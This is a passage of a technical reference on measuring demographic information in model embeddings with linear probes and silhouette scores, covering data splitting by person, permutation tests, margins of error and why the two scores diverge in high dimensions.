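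The last step is to score the chosen probe once on the test set. If the researcher changes the layer or the penalty after a disappointing result and scores the probe again, they are using the test set as a second validation set. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a published exchange about Saeb and colleagues' work on data splitting, treats this reuse as the main remaining problem in studies that correctly split their data by person.

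When data is limited, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into parts called folds, for example five, then train a probe on four and predict the fifth. They repeat this until every example has a prediction from a probe that did not train on it. If they tune the penalty, they have to do so using only the four training folds in each round.

### Keeping each person on one side of the split

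If people contribute several scans or messages each, all the samples from one person must go into the same part of the split. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people and ten recordings of each person's walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. If the test person is absent from the training data, speed is nearly useless and accuracy is about 50%. If the recordings are split at random, a flexible classifier scores 100% because it learns each person's speed and diagnosis (0.4 means healthy, 0.6 means ill) rather than how the disease affects walking.

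A logistic regression on speed alone couldn't do this, because healthy and ill people alternate along the line and the regression can only set a single threshold. In an embedding, it has hundreds of dimensions. Suppose 200 patients have ten scans each, each patient's scans lie very close together, and a probe is trained to predict sex from 768-number embeddings that contain no information about it. Splitting the scans at random puts almost every patient in both the training and test data. The probe only has to find a flat boundary that puts each patient's clump of scans on the correct side, and in 768 dimensions one almost always exists. The test scans fall into the same clumps, so test accuracy can be close to 100%. With a split by patient, it would be close to 50%.

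In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026), embeddings trained to distinguish individual patients' eyes in retinal photographs do so clearly, but they separate the sexes much less clearly. A probe for sex on such embeddings would score much higher if the same patients appeared in both its training and test sets.

Saeb and colleagues compared splitting by recording with splitting by person, using smartphone recordings of people sitting, walking and climbing stairs. With two people and two folds, the error in recognising the activity was 2% when they split by recording and 27% when they split by person. With 30 people and 30 folds, the errors were about 2% and 7%. In their simulations, the gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise, but did not disappear.

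Splitting by recording instead of by person is a common mistake. Almost half the studies that Saeb and colleagues reviewed had made it. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in most of 63 papers that used brain recordings to detect disorders. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson’s Disease Detection*, a 2026 review of detection from handwriting, found only four studies that explicitly reported splitting by person. If a paper uses repeated samples from the same people and doesn't say how it split them, readers have good reason to distrust its reported accuracy.

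The one exception is a system that will only ever serve people already in its training data. For that case, Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting by time, with earlier records for training and later ones for testing. Subgroup probes rarely fit this case, because they usually test whether a new person's group can be predicted from their embedding.

Chen and colleagues split their data into training and test sets by patient for sex and race, but by case for age, because a patient's age changes between visits. A patient with two biopsies a year apart could therefore be in both sets, usually in the same age band. This may have inflated the average AUC of 0.733 for age, but probably only modestly, because the data contain only about 1.3 cases per patient.

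### Accuracy, AUC and log loss

Accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) and log loss are all ways to score a fitted probe. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of group B gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of group A, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every member of B scores above every member of A. Log loss depends on the values of the predicted probabilities, not just their order.

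Four probes on the original six points show the difference.

| Weight and bias | Boundary | Accuracy | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, b = −7 | 3.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.019 |
| w = 4, b = −14 | 3.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.0008 |
| w = 0.2, b = −0.7 | 3.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.48 |
| w = 2, b = −11 | 5.5 | 83% | 1 | 0.28 |

The last probe misclassifies the point at 5 because its boundary is misplaced. Its AUC is still 1 because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The third probe classifies every point correctly, but its predicted probabilities are so close to 0.5 that its log loss is the worst of the four.

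Log loss is high when a probe is very confident and wrong. If a new member of group B turns up at 1, the first two probes both misclassify it and lose the same amount of accuracy, but the log loss for that point is 5 with w = 2 and 10 with w = 4. Log loss is a good guide for choosing the penalty because it reflects overconfidence and changes smoothly, whereas accuracy changes in jumps.

Accuracy is the easiest score to interpret, but it depends on the classification threshold and the groups' sizes. If 90% of patients are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate, so papers that compare groups of unequal size often report balanced accuracy or AUC instead.

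An AUC from one paper is not comparable with an accuracy from another. For the two overlapping clouds described earlier, the best flat boundary has an accuracy of 77%, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. The chest X-ray probe in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had an AUC of 0.92 for identifying female patients. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both sexes, that AUC would correspond to an accuracy of about 84% on equal numbers of male and female patients.

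### A subgroup probe in practice

Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients with 44,622 images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to measure how strongly three frozen image encoders represent sex, race and age. They took the final image embedding from BiomedCLIP and the CLS vector from DINOv2 and RAD-DINO. They averaged each patient's vectors so that every patient contributed one point and could not appear on both sides of a split.

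They trained linear probes with five-fold cross-validation, so each patient's prediction came from a probe that had not seen that patient. They used AdamW, a gradient-based training method, for 30 passes through the data. They set a small fixed weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, instead of tuning a penalty. For race, they left out patients recorded as "Unknown" or "Other". They grouped age into four bands.

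Their standardisation differs slightly from the procedure above. They computed the means and standard deviations on 10,500 of the patients, and each held-out fold included some of these patients. The effect is almost certainly negligible, because the sample is large and the calculation uses no labels.

They measured the probe's overall performance by computing the AUC for each group against all the others and averaging over the groups. They also scored each patient by the probability that the probe assigned to the patient's true group, corrected for how common each group was in the training data. For example, if 80% of training patients are men and the probe gives a new patient an 80% chance of being a man, the image has added no information, so the corrected probability is 50%.

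In the same study, Askari and Golnari trained a second set of linear probes to check how much demographic information remained after they had tried to erase it. These probes used stronger weight decay, 20 training passes instead of 30, extra weight on rare groups and no correction for group frequency. They caution that the two sets of values differ for this reason. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) also lists the penalty, the optimiser, early stopping, how unequal groups are handled and the data split among the choices that affect a probe's result. A paper that reports only "linear probe, AUC 0.85" leaves out most of what another researcher would need to reproduce the result.

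## Chance levels and uncertainty with small or unequal groups

To interpret either score, a researcher needs to know its expected value when the groups do not differ and how much it can vary around that value by chance. Both the expected value and the variation depend on the number of people in each group.

### Scores for groups that do not differ

In a dataset of 900 men and 100 women, always guessing "man" is 90% accurate. This is the majority baseline, which equals the largest group's share of the data. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each group, so always guessing "man" scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. With three groups, always guessing the same group would score 33%.

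| Probe | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "man" | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Ordinary probe | 880 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 92% | 69% |
| Probe with women weighted more heavily | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 80% |

The third probe is less accurate than a constant guess but correctly identifies far more of the women. A researcher can train a probe like this by giving each woman nine times the weight of a man in the log loss. AUC has a baseline of 0.5 whatever the group sizes, at least in a single held-out test set.

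*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) shows why an accuracy should be reported with its baseline. A clustering algorithm sorted 619 khipus, knotted cords that the Inka Empire used to keep records, into three clusters. A very simple classifier could predict a khipu's cluster with 91.4% accuracy from how completely cataloguers had recorded it, compared with a baseline of 71.6% for always guessing the largest cluster. After Contreras removed empty, poorly documented and doubtful records and clustered the remaining 430 again, the classifier's accuracy was 71.6%, below the new baseline of 74.5%.

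The silhouette score's chance level is close to zero for two groups. If the labels are random, both groups are random samples of the same data, so a(i) and b(i) are equal on average. With more groups, the chance level is slightly negative because b(i) is the smallest of several noisy averages and so tends to be lower than a(i).

This effect is larger when distances vary more, when there are more groups, and when the groups are smaller. If the distances from a point have a standard deviation of half their mean, the average distance to a random group of 100 points varies by about 5%. With three groups, the lower of the average distances to the other two groups is typically about 3% too low, which gives a score of about −0.03. With ten groups, the score is about −0.07. If each group has only ten points, these scores are roughly three times as far below zero.

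### Why training accuracy is uninformative

The limit of 769 training points, up to which a probe in 768 dimensions can fit even random labels, is not a sharp one. Thomas Cover worked out what happens with more points, in a result best known from a 1965 paper. The formula also appears in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. For N points and d adjustable weights, including the bias, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

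C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The total number of labellings is 2 to the power N. The formula requires points in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the N existing points can be extended to the new point in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point leaves one fewer free weight, so C(N, d−1) labellings can be extended in both ways. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives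 the formula.

On a line, a boundary has two weights (w and b), so the formula reduces to 2N. For six points, a boundary can produce 12 of the 64 possible labellings. Ten come from the five places to cut between neighbours, each with two choices of which side is A, and the other two are all A and all B.

An embedding of 768 numbers gives d = 769, so exactly half of all labellings are separable at 1,538 points. More than 99.9% are separable at 1,400 points, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at 1,700. Perfect training accuracy on 1,000 patients is therefore no evidence that the embeddings contain the label. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, expect most probes to reach almost perfect training accuracy. With several thousand patients, random labels are no longer perfectly separable, but training accuracy is still inflated, so only held-out accuracy is useful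 evidence.

Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that one boundary that fits the training data perfectly puts it in group A and another puts it in group B. For random separable labels and d = 769, about 96% of new points are ambiguous after 1,538 training points, and about half are after 2,307. The calculation leaves out the tendency of real categories to cluster, which is why probes can generalise from far fewer examples than this.

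### The permutation test

A permutation test measures what chance produces for the data at hand, with its own group sizes and number of dimensions.

1. Compute the score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs and leave the embeddings unchanged. Group sizes stay the same.
3. Recompute the score. The silhouette score can reuse the same table of distances. A probe has to be trained again from the beginning, including any step that used the labels, such as tuning the penalty or choosing a layer.
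4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the labels are unrelated to the embeddings. The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, p can be exactly zero, and *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this matters in practice. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and none has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove these false positives, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. An auditor who probes for ten attributes at each of twelve layers runs 120 tests, and should expect about six p-values below 0.05 by luck alone.

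Small samples limit how low a permutation test's p-value can go. There are only 20 ways to label three of the six points on a line A and the other three B. The real labelling and the one with A and B swapped both have a silhouette score of 0.725, and no other labelling scores as high. The exact p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, even though the groups don't overlap.

If each person contributes several inputs and the label belongs to the person, the researcher has to shuffle labels between people, so that all of one person's inputs get the same new label. Two groups of ten people will differ somewhat by chance, however many inputs each person contributes. Shuffling labels across individual inputs gives each person a mixture of labels, so the scores from shuffled labels don't reflect those chance differences, and the real score looks more surprising than it is.

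Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used whole-person shuffling, in which all of a person's recordings keep the same label, to expose a different error. Their data included voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, and they deliberately split the recordings at random instead of by person. With shuffled labels, the AUC of their classifier (a random forest, which is more flexible than a logistic regression) was centred on 0.95, because it was recognising voices from the training data. The AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so although it was far above 0.5, there was little or no sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease.

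When a label varies within a person, such as whether a scan came before or after treatment, the researcher should shuffle it within each person. The neuroimaging paper *Multi-level block permutation* calls this "within-block" exchangeability, as distinct from "whole-block" exchangeability, where each person's data are shuffled as a unit.

Shuffling labels only among similar items can also hold other properties constant. *EuclidFM* (2026) tests whether embeddings of objects in a sky survey cluster by a "point-like" label, and shuffles that label only among objects of similar brightness in the same part of the sky. The shuffled scores therefore include any clustering due to brightness and location. A hospital auditor could shuffle sex labels only among patients scanned at the same site.

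### Thirty-seven emeralds

In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) ran the permutation test on 37 photographs of emeralds, which a gemologist had graded as clear (21), moderately flawed (9) or heavily flawed (7). They computed 768-number embeddings with four frozen encoders and trained logistic-regression probes with leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time. They repeated the whole procedure with 1,000 shuffles of the labels. They scored each run by the AUC for each grade against the other two, averaged over the three grades.

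| Embeddings | Accuracy | AUC | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 56.8% | 0.474 | – |
| Supervised encoder | 59.5% | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| SigLIP2 | 48.6% | 0.735 | 0.011 |
| MAE | 48.6% | 0.636 | 0.053 |
| DINOv3 | 43.2% | 0.625 | 0.079 |

The random numbers reach 56.8% accuracy because that is the majority baseline (21 of 37). SigLIP2 gets only 18 correct, so it looks worse than random numbers on accuracy alone, but its AUC is well above chance. Its probe tends to rank the stones in the right order but often puts the cut-offs between grades in the wrong place.

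Hackett and colleagues left out the added 1s, so SigLIP2's p-value should be 12/1,001, or 0.012, which makes no practical difference here. The number of tests matters more. They report 20 p-values, for five sets of features and four kinds of classifier. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require p below 0.0025, and none of the 20 is that low. But the correction is strict for tests that share the same 37 stones, and Hackett and colleagues had named the linear probes as their main analysis, so the results for the supervised encoder and SigLIP2 are reasonable, though not strong, evidence of decodability. Each p-value compares an encoder with chance, not with another encoder.

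The most flexible classifier, XGBoost, got an AUC of 0.689 from the random numbers and 0.713 from MAE's embeddings (p = 0.023). With 37 examples, a single run on noise can produce an AUC close to one that is statistically significant by the usual threshold.

Leave-one-out testing also lowers the chance level. In a dataset of 50 women and 50 men, holding out a woman leaves 49 women and 50 men for training, so a probe that finds nothing useful leans slightly toward "man". Holding out a man makes it lean toward "woman". The held-out women therefore get slightly lower scores for "woman" than the held-out men do, and because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, even a tiny difference can lower it substantially. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that logistic regressions on random data had an average AUC of 0.23 instead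 of 0.5.

A permutation test accounts for this because the shuffled labels go through the same leave-one-out procedure, but the reported AUC may still be too low. Austin and colleagues suggest also dropping a random training example from the opposite group each time one is held out, which keeps the training set's group balance constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regressions from 0.74 to 0.81.

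### When an algorithm chose the groups

Shuffling labels is a fair test for known subgroups but not for clusters an algorithm found in the same data. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) reports a silhouette score of 0.318 for clusters of students, compared with an average of −0.122 over 100 shuffles of the cluster labels. The p-value is 0.0099, or 1/101, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. But an algorithm's clusters almost always score higher than shuffled labels, even on data with no real groups, such as points spread evenly along a line.

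A fairer comparison is to run the same algorithm on artificial data without clusters. Contreras did this for the full set of khipus, whose silhouette score was 0.062, using two kinds of artificial data and 1,000 runs of each. The p-value was 0.036 against data drawn from a single normal distribution, but 0.949 against data in which each feature had been shuffled separately. The shuffled data scored 0.259 on average, far higher than the real khipus. Contreras attributes the first result to the features' skewed, zero-heavy distributions, which shuffling preserves and the normal distribution lacks. A p-value for clusters found this way therefore means little without knowing how the artificial data were generated.

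### Margins of error

The standard error of a probe's accuracy p on n independent test cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60% accuracy on 100 cases, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors each way, from 50% to 70%, so the result is barely distinguishable from the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing between two groups. With the same accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

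According to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, accuracy on 200 test cases from two equally likely classes has to exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level and 61% at the 0.001 level. Accuracy can be much higher by chance in smaller studies. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that the neuroscientists Combrisson and Jerbi found that classifiers could reach 70% on small datasets with uninformative labels.

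The smaller group largely determines the uncertainty of balanced accuracy. Suppose a test set has 180 men and 20 women, and the probe classifies 80% of each group correctly. The standard error is 2.8 points for ordinary accuracy and 4.7 points for balanced accuracy. Almost all of the latter comes from the 20 women, so testing another 1,000 men would barely reduce it.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. For 20 correct out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero, although an exact 95% interval runs from 83% to 100%. If each person contributes several inputs, the effective n is closer to the number of people than to the number of inputs. The formula also accounts only for chance variation in the test sample, so researchers with little training data should repeat the analysis with different splits.

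Two probes tested on the same people need a paired comparison. Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one probe is right. If, among 100 people, probe A alone is right 12 times and probe B alone 5 times, the statistic is (12 − 5)²/(12 + 5) = 2.9. That is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level, so probe A's 7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

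The silhouette score has no equally simple formula for its uncertainty, because every point's value depends on all the other points. The usual alternative, the bootstrap, recomputes the score on people drawn at random with replacement. But drawing the same person twice creates a pair at distance zero, which makes the group look tighter. In a group of ten, this lowers the average within-group distance, a(i), by about 10%. Drawing random subsets without replacement avoids this problem, but the spread of scores between subsets then has to be adjusted for their smaller size.

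*Tutorial* (Dalmaijer, 2023) recommends at least about 30 people per subgroup for studies that look for unknown subgroups, and therefore at least 300 in total if one subgroup makes up 10% of the population. This recommendation assumes the subgroups are far apart. Detecting a small shift between known groups can take many more people.

### Averaging silhouette values over points or over groups

The standard silhouette score is an average over points, so a large group dominates it just as it dominates accuracy. If the 900 men have a mean silhouette value of 0.6 and the 100 women have −0.2, the average over points is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. Averaging within each group first and then across groups gives (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Only the second figure is low enough to suggest that most women are closer to the men than to one another.

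In the simulation by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the average silhouette over points and the average over groups were both 0.623 when the four groups were equal in size. Adding 5,000 points to a group far from the others raised the average over points by 41%, to about 0.88, although two of the other groups still overlapped as much as before. The average over groups hardly changed. When the enlarged group was close to others, the average over points fell. Python's scikit-learn averages over points, but the R package clusterCrit averages over groups, so two papers could report different scores for identical data.

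Averaging over groups can give too much influence to noise in small groups (Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos, 2026). If one of two groups has five members, those five people determine half the score. *Composite Silhouette* proposes a weighted mixture of the average over groups and the average over individual points for choosing the number of clusters. For known subgroups, it is simpler to report each group's mean silhouette value and size.

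Unequal groups also make the score less reliable for choosing the number of clusters. In *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated networks and picked the number of clusters that gave the highest silhouette score. In one setting with 600 nodes and three clearly separated communities, this gave the right number in all 200 runs when the communities were equal in size, but in none when one community had 80% of the nodes and the other two had 10% each.

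The usual error was to merge the two small communities. For a node in the large community, b is the average distance to the nodes in the nearer small community. After a merger, b is the average distance to the nodes in both, which is the same or higher. The scores of the large community's nodes, which make up 80% of the total, therefore stay the same or rise, and this can outweigh any loss for the other 20%.

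The method could choose the correct number of clusters and still get the clusters wrong. In one unequal setting, it found three clusters in 71% of runs, but the median adjusted Rand index was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true communities and 0 is chance. Teng and colleagues also found cases where imbalance did no harm, such as networks in which every pair of nodes was connected and the connections within communities were clearly stronger. Their results show how little small groups may count in an average over points, but they concern networks and the choice of a cluster number, so they don't show that a label-based silhouette fails for unequal groups.

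### Statistical significance and size

A p-value measures how unlikely a score at least this high would be if the labels were random, not how far apart the groups are. Suppose two equal groups form normally distributed clouds whose centres are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The best possible probe is 54% accurate. On 10,000 test cases the standard error is 0.5 points, so this accuracy is eight standard errors above chance and the p-value is tiny. Yet the probe misclassifies about 46% of people, and the label-based silhouette is barely above zero. In the example of six points on a line, the groups are completely separated but the p-value is 0.10.

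A paper that reports "significant separation (p < 0.001)" may therefore have found a difference too small to matter for any individual. With 100 test cases, the same 54% accuracy would be less than one standard error above chance, and the paper would probably have reported no separation.

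## Why the two scores can disagree

The two scores disagree mainly because a probe can rely on one direction out of hundreds, while every direction contributes to the distances in the silhouette score. The derivations and worked numbers below are original to this reference unless a source is cited.

### Two round clouds in many dimensions

Suppose two groups of equal size each form a round, normally distributed cloud in *d* dimensions. Each cloud has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the centroids are a distance δ apart.

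The best flat boundary lies halfway between the centroids, at right angles to the line that joins them. Along that line, each group has a standard deviation of σ, and its centroid is δ/2 from the boundary. The share of points on the correct side is therefore

accuracy = Φ(δ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives a more general version, for normal groups that are stretched in the same way. The error rate is then Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the largest separation between the centroids along any direction, measured in standard deviations. The number of dimensions appears in neither formula.

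It does appear in the silhouette score. For two points from the same group, the difference in each coordinate has a variance of 2σ², so their squared distance averages 2dσ². For two points from different groups, the average is higher by δ². With many dimensions, individual distances vary little compared with their size, so a(i) is close to √(2dσ²) and b(i) is close to √(2dσ² + δ²). This gives

silhouette ≈ 1 − √( 2dσ² / (2dσ² + δ²) )

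The table shows both scores for centroids four standard deviations apart (δ = 4σ). The approximation is rough in one dimension, so the silhouette in that row was calculated directly.

| Dimensions | Best linear accuracy | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 0.04 |
| 768 | 97.7% | 0.005 |

In 768 dimensions, two points from the same group are typically 39.2σ apart and two points from different groups 39.4σ apart. Individual distances vary by about 1σ in either direction, so it is almost impossible to tell from the distance between two points whether they belong to the same group. *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data* (Chan and Hall, 2009) describes the same problem for classifiers that assign a point to the group of its nearest neighbour. Noise from components that carry no group information can obscure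 the few that do.

The best boundary gives 97.7% accuracy, but a probe has to learn that boundary from data. In 768 dimensions, a simple classifier that puts its boundary halfway between the groups' training centroids would reach about 97% accuracy with 1,000 training examples, but only about 88% with 100. More data brings the probe closer to 97.7% but leaves the silhouette score at about 0.005. That score is tiny, but with 1,000 people a permutation test would easily distinguish it from zero.

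### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The 767 directions unrelated to the group add about the same amount, 767 × 2σ², to every squared distance. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) derive this effect in *How high is 'high'?* for a general model of data with independent noise.

The six points on a line from the earlier examples (0, 1 and 2 in group A, and 5, 6 and 7 in group B) show the effect without any randomness. If each point gets its own extra coordinate, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for the other five, every squared distance between points rises by 100. The silhouette score falls from 0.725 to 0.10. A boundary at 3.5 on the original coordinate still divides the groups without error, and the order of the distances by length hasn't changed.

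Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this construction to prove that a silhouette score can shrink by any factor while the neighbours keep their order. They applied it to measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions and produced an "impostor" dataset with a much lower silhouette score but the same ranking of distances. A silhouette score can therefore be close to zero even when every point is closer to all members of its own group than to any member of the other.

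### When extra dimensions do less harm

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how much the score will shrink. If the variance within groups differs between directions, the sum of the variances over all directions replaces dσ² in the silhouette formula. A 768-dimensional embedding might have only as much total variance as 20 directions with a standard deviation of σ each. With centroids 4σ apart, its silhouette score would then be about 0.15 instead of 0.005.

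Sansford and colleagues use a related quantity, the total variance divided by the largest variance along any single direction. This ratio is 768 if all 768 directions vary equally, and 2 if one direction has half the total variance. When the ratio is large, distances between points in unstructured data are nearly equal. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) cites a similar finding, that distances vary more when the coordinates are strongly correlated. Coordinates of real embeddings are often correlated, so the last row of the table is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect from real embeddings.

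Extra dimensions may also contain information about the groups. If the groups differ by one standard deviation on every coordinate, then δ² = dσ², which grows as fast as the noise, so the silhouette formula gives 0.18 for any number of dimensions. The scores still disagree, but only because the best linear accuracy rises from 94% with 10 dimensions to almost exactly 100% with 100.

This helps explain some results that seem to contradict the table. Tomašev and Radovanović (2016), in *Clustering Evaluation in High-Dimensional Data*, simulated 10,000 points in 2 to 20 normally distributed groups, with 2 to 300 dimensions. The silhouette score of the true groups rose with the number of dimensions. The added dimensions probably helped separate the groups, as they do when group centres differ on every coordinate. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) likewise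 found that most measures of cluster quality kept or gained sensitivity in high dimensions if the groups were well separated.

Tomašev and Radovanović also scored the clusters that k-means found in the same data. The silhouette score of these clusters could fall as dimensions were added, even though k-means recovered the true groups better. With few dimensions, k-means can split overlapping groups into compact clusters that score well but don't match the groups. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) conjectures that adding dimensions at first helps measures like the silhouette score, because the new dimensions are informative, but later hurts them, because distances become too similar. These results all concern informative dimensions, so they give little reason to expect the silhouette score to reveal a sex difference in an encoder trained to detect pneumonia.

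The silhouette formula also explains a puzzling result from Dalmaijer and colleagues. Their simulated groups had silhouette scores below 0.5 even when the groups differed by 2.1 standard deviations on all 15 features. If the features are uncorrelated, that difference puts the centroids 8.1 standard deviations apart, and a flat boundary misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 points, but the formula gives a silhouette score of only 0.44.

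Multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve distances, reduced those data to two dimensions and removed much of the irrelevant variation. The silhouette score then passed 0.5 if at least two-thirds of the features differed by 2.1 standard deviations. K-means recovered the true groups about equally well with and without this step, so the higher silhouette scores did not mean that more information could be recovered.

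The two scores should agree when variation within groups stays about the same and only the distance between groups changes, because both formulas increase with δ. *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) may be an example. It compared several sets of image classes using embeddings from a single encoder, and probe accuracy was strongly related to silhouette score (R² above 0.98). Encoders differ in total variance as well as in class distances, so that result gives little reason to expect the two scores to rank encoders similarly.

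### Stretching the space

An invertible linear map, which rotates, stretches or shears the space without flattening any direction, can't change the best accuracy of a flat boundary. If the map multiplies a coordinate by 10, the probe can divide that coordinate's weight by 10 and get the same sum w · x + b for every point. For any other invertible linear map, a new set of weights also reproduces the old sums. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear map into a space with more dimensions also preserves linear separability if it doesn't merge any two points.

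An unpenalised logistic regression fitted to the transformed points therefore makes the same predictions as before, if its log loss has a minimum. On perfectly separable training data the loss has no minimum, and the optimiser may reach a different boundary after the transformation. A penalised probe's predictions can also change, because the penalty makes the probe sensitive to the scale of its inputs.

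The silhouette score is guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all distances, while uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number. Any other linear map changes some distances relative to others, which can raise or lower the score.

Stretching the two 768-dimensional clouds tenfold along the direction that separates them raises the silhouette score given by the formula from 0.005 to about 0.28, while the best linear accuracy stays at 97.7%. The average squared distance within a group rises from 1,536σ² to 1,734σ², because the stretched direction now contributes 200σ² instead of 2σ². The squared distance between the centroids rises from 16σ² to 1,600σ². Averaging the silhouette values point by point gives about 0.26 instead of 0.28, because the stretched direction now has so much influence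 that distances vary more.

A neural network that receives the embeddings can do the same thing, since its next layer usually starts with a linear map. The label-based silhouette can therefore be 0.005 in one layer and much higher in the next, even if the next layer adds no new information about the group.

Researchers can also make the two scores disagree by accident when they standardise the embeddings. Standardising each coordinate is an invertible linear map, so it doesn't change the best accuracy an unpenalised probe can reach, but it can change the silhouette score a lot. If researchers standardise the embeddings for the probe and compute the silhouette score on the raw ones, the two scores describe embeddings with different distances between points.

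An extreme version is to project the embeddings onto the probe's direction before computing the silhouette score. For the two clouds, this would raise the score from 0.005 to 0.69, as in the table's row for one dimension. But the probe is trained on the labels to find the direction that best separates the groups, so even on held-out data, the score would measure something closer to probe accuracy than to compactness in the original space.

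### Groups with the same centroid

The silhouette score can also be clearly above zero when a linear probe performs at chance. Suppose two groups of equal size share a centroid but differ in spread, like the scans from one hospital and from many hospitals in the earlier two-dimensional example. The tight group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the broad group has one of 3.

In *d* dimensions, the average squared distance is 2d between two members of the tight group, 18d between two members of the broad group and 10d between members of different groups. When *d* is large, a point in the tight group has a silhouette value of 1 − √(2/10), or 0.55. A point in the broad group is closer on average to the tight group than to its own, so its value is √(10/18) − 1, or −0.25. The mean of these two values is 0.15.

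Logistic regression doesn't benefit from this difference. Because both clouds are symmetrical around the same centre, reversing the sign of every weight leaves the log loss unchanged, and the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. With plenty of data, the probe therefore gives every point a probability of about 0.5. A flat boundary placed off-centre could classify 62% of points correctly by cutting off a region that contains mostly members of the broad group. Minimising log loss doesn't find that boundary, so the probe's failure doesn't prove that no flat boundary beats chance.

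A classifier that uses each vector's distance from the shared centroid would be almost perfect. In 768 dimensions, this distance averages 27.7 in the tight group (standard deviation 0.7) and 83 in the broad group (standard deviation 2.1), so a threshold of 50 separates them. But a nearest-neighbour classifier would fail. Chan and Hall show that with enough dimensions it assigns nearly every point to the group with the smaller variance, because even members of the broad group are closer to members of the tight group than to each other.

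The mean of 0.15 also depends on the groups' sizes. If the broad group has nine times as many points as the tight one, the mean over all points falls to −0.17, even though neither group changes shape.

### When positive silhouette values guarantee a flat boundary

One version of the silhouette score averages *squared* distances. If every point in two groups has a positive silhouette value under this version, then some flat boundary separates the groups in the sample without error.

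To prove this, write m_A and m_B for the two centroids, and V_A and V_B for each group's average squared distance from its own centroid. For any point *x*, the average squared distance to all members of A is

‖x − m_A‖² + V_A

because the members' deviations from their centroid cancel out. The same holds for B. If *x* belongs to A, the silhouette calculation leaves out its distance of zero to itself, so a(x) can only be equal to or larger than this expression. A positive silhouette value means that a(x) is smaller than b(x), and therefore

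‖x − m_A‖² + V_A < ‖x − m_B‖² + V_B

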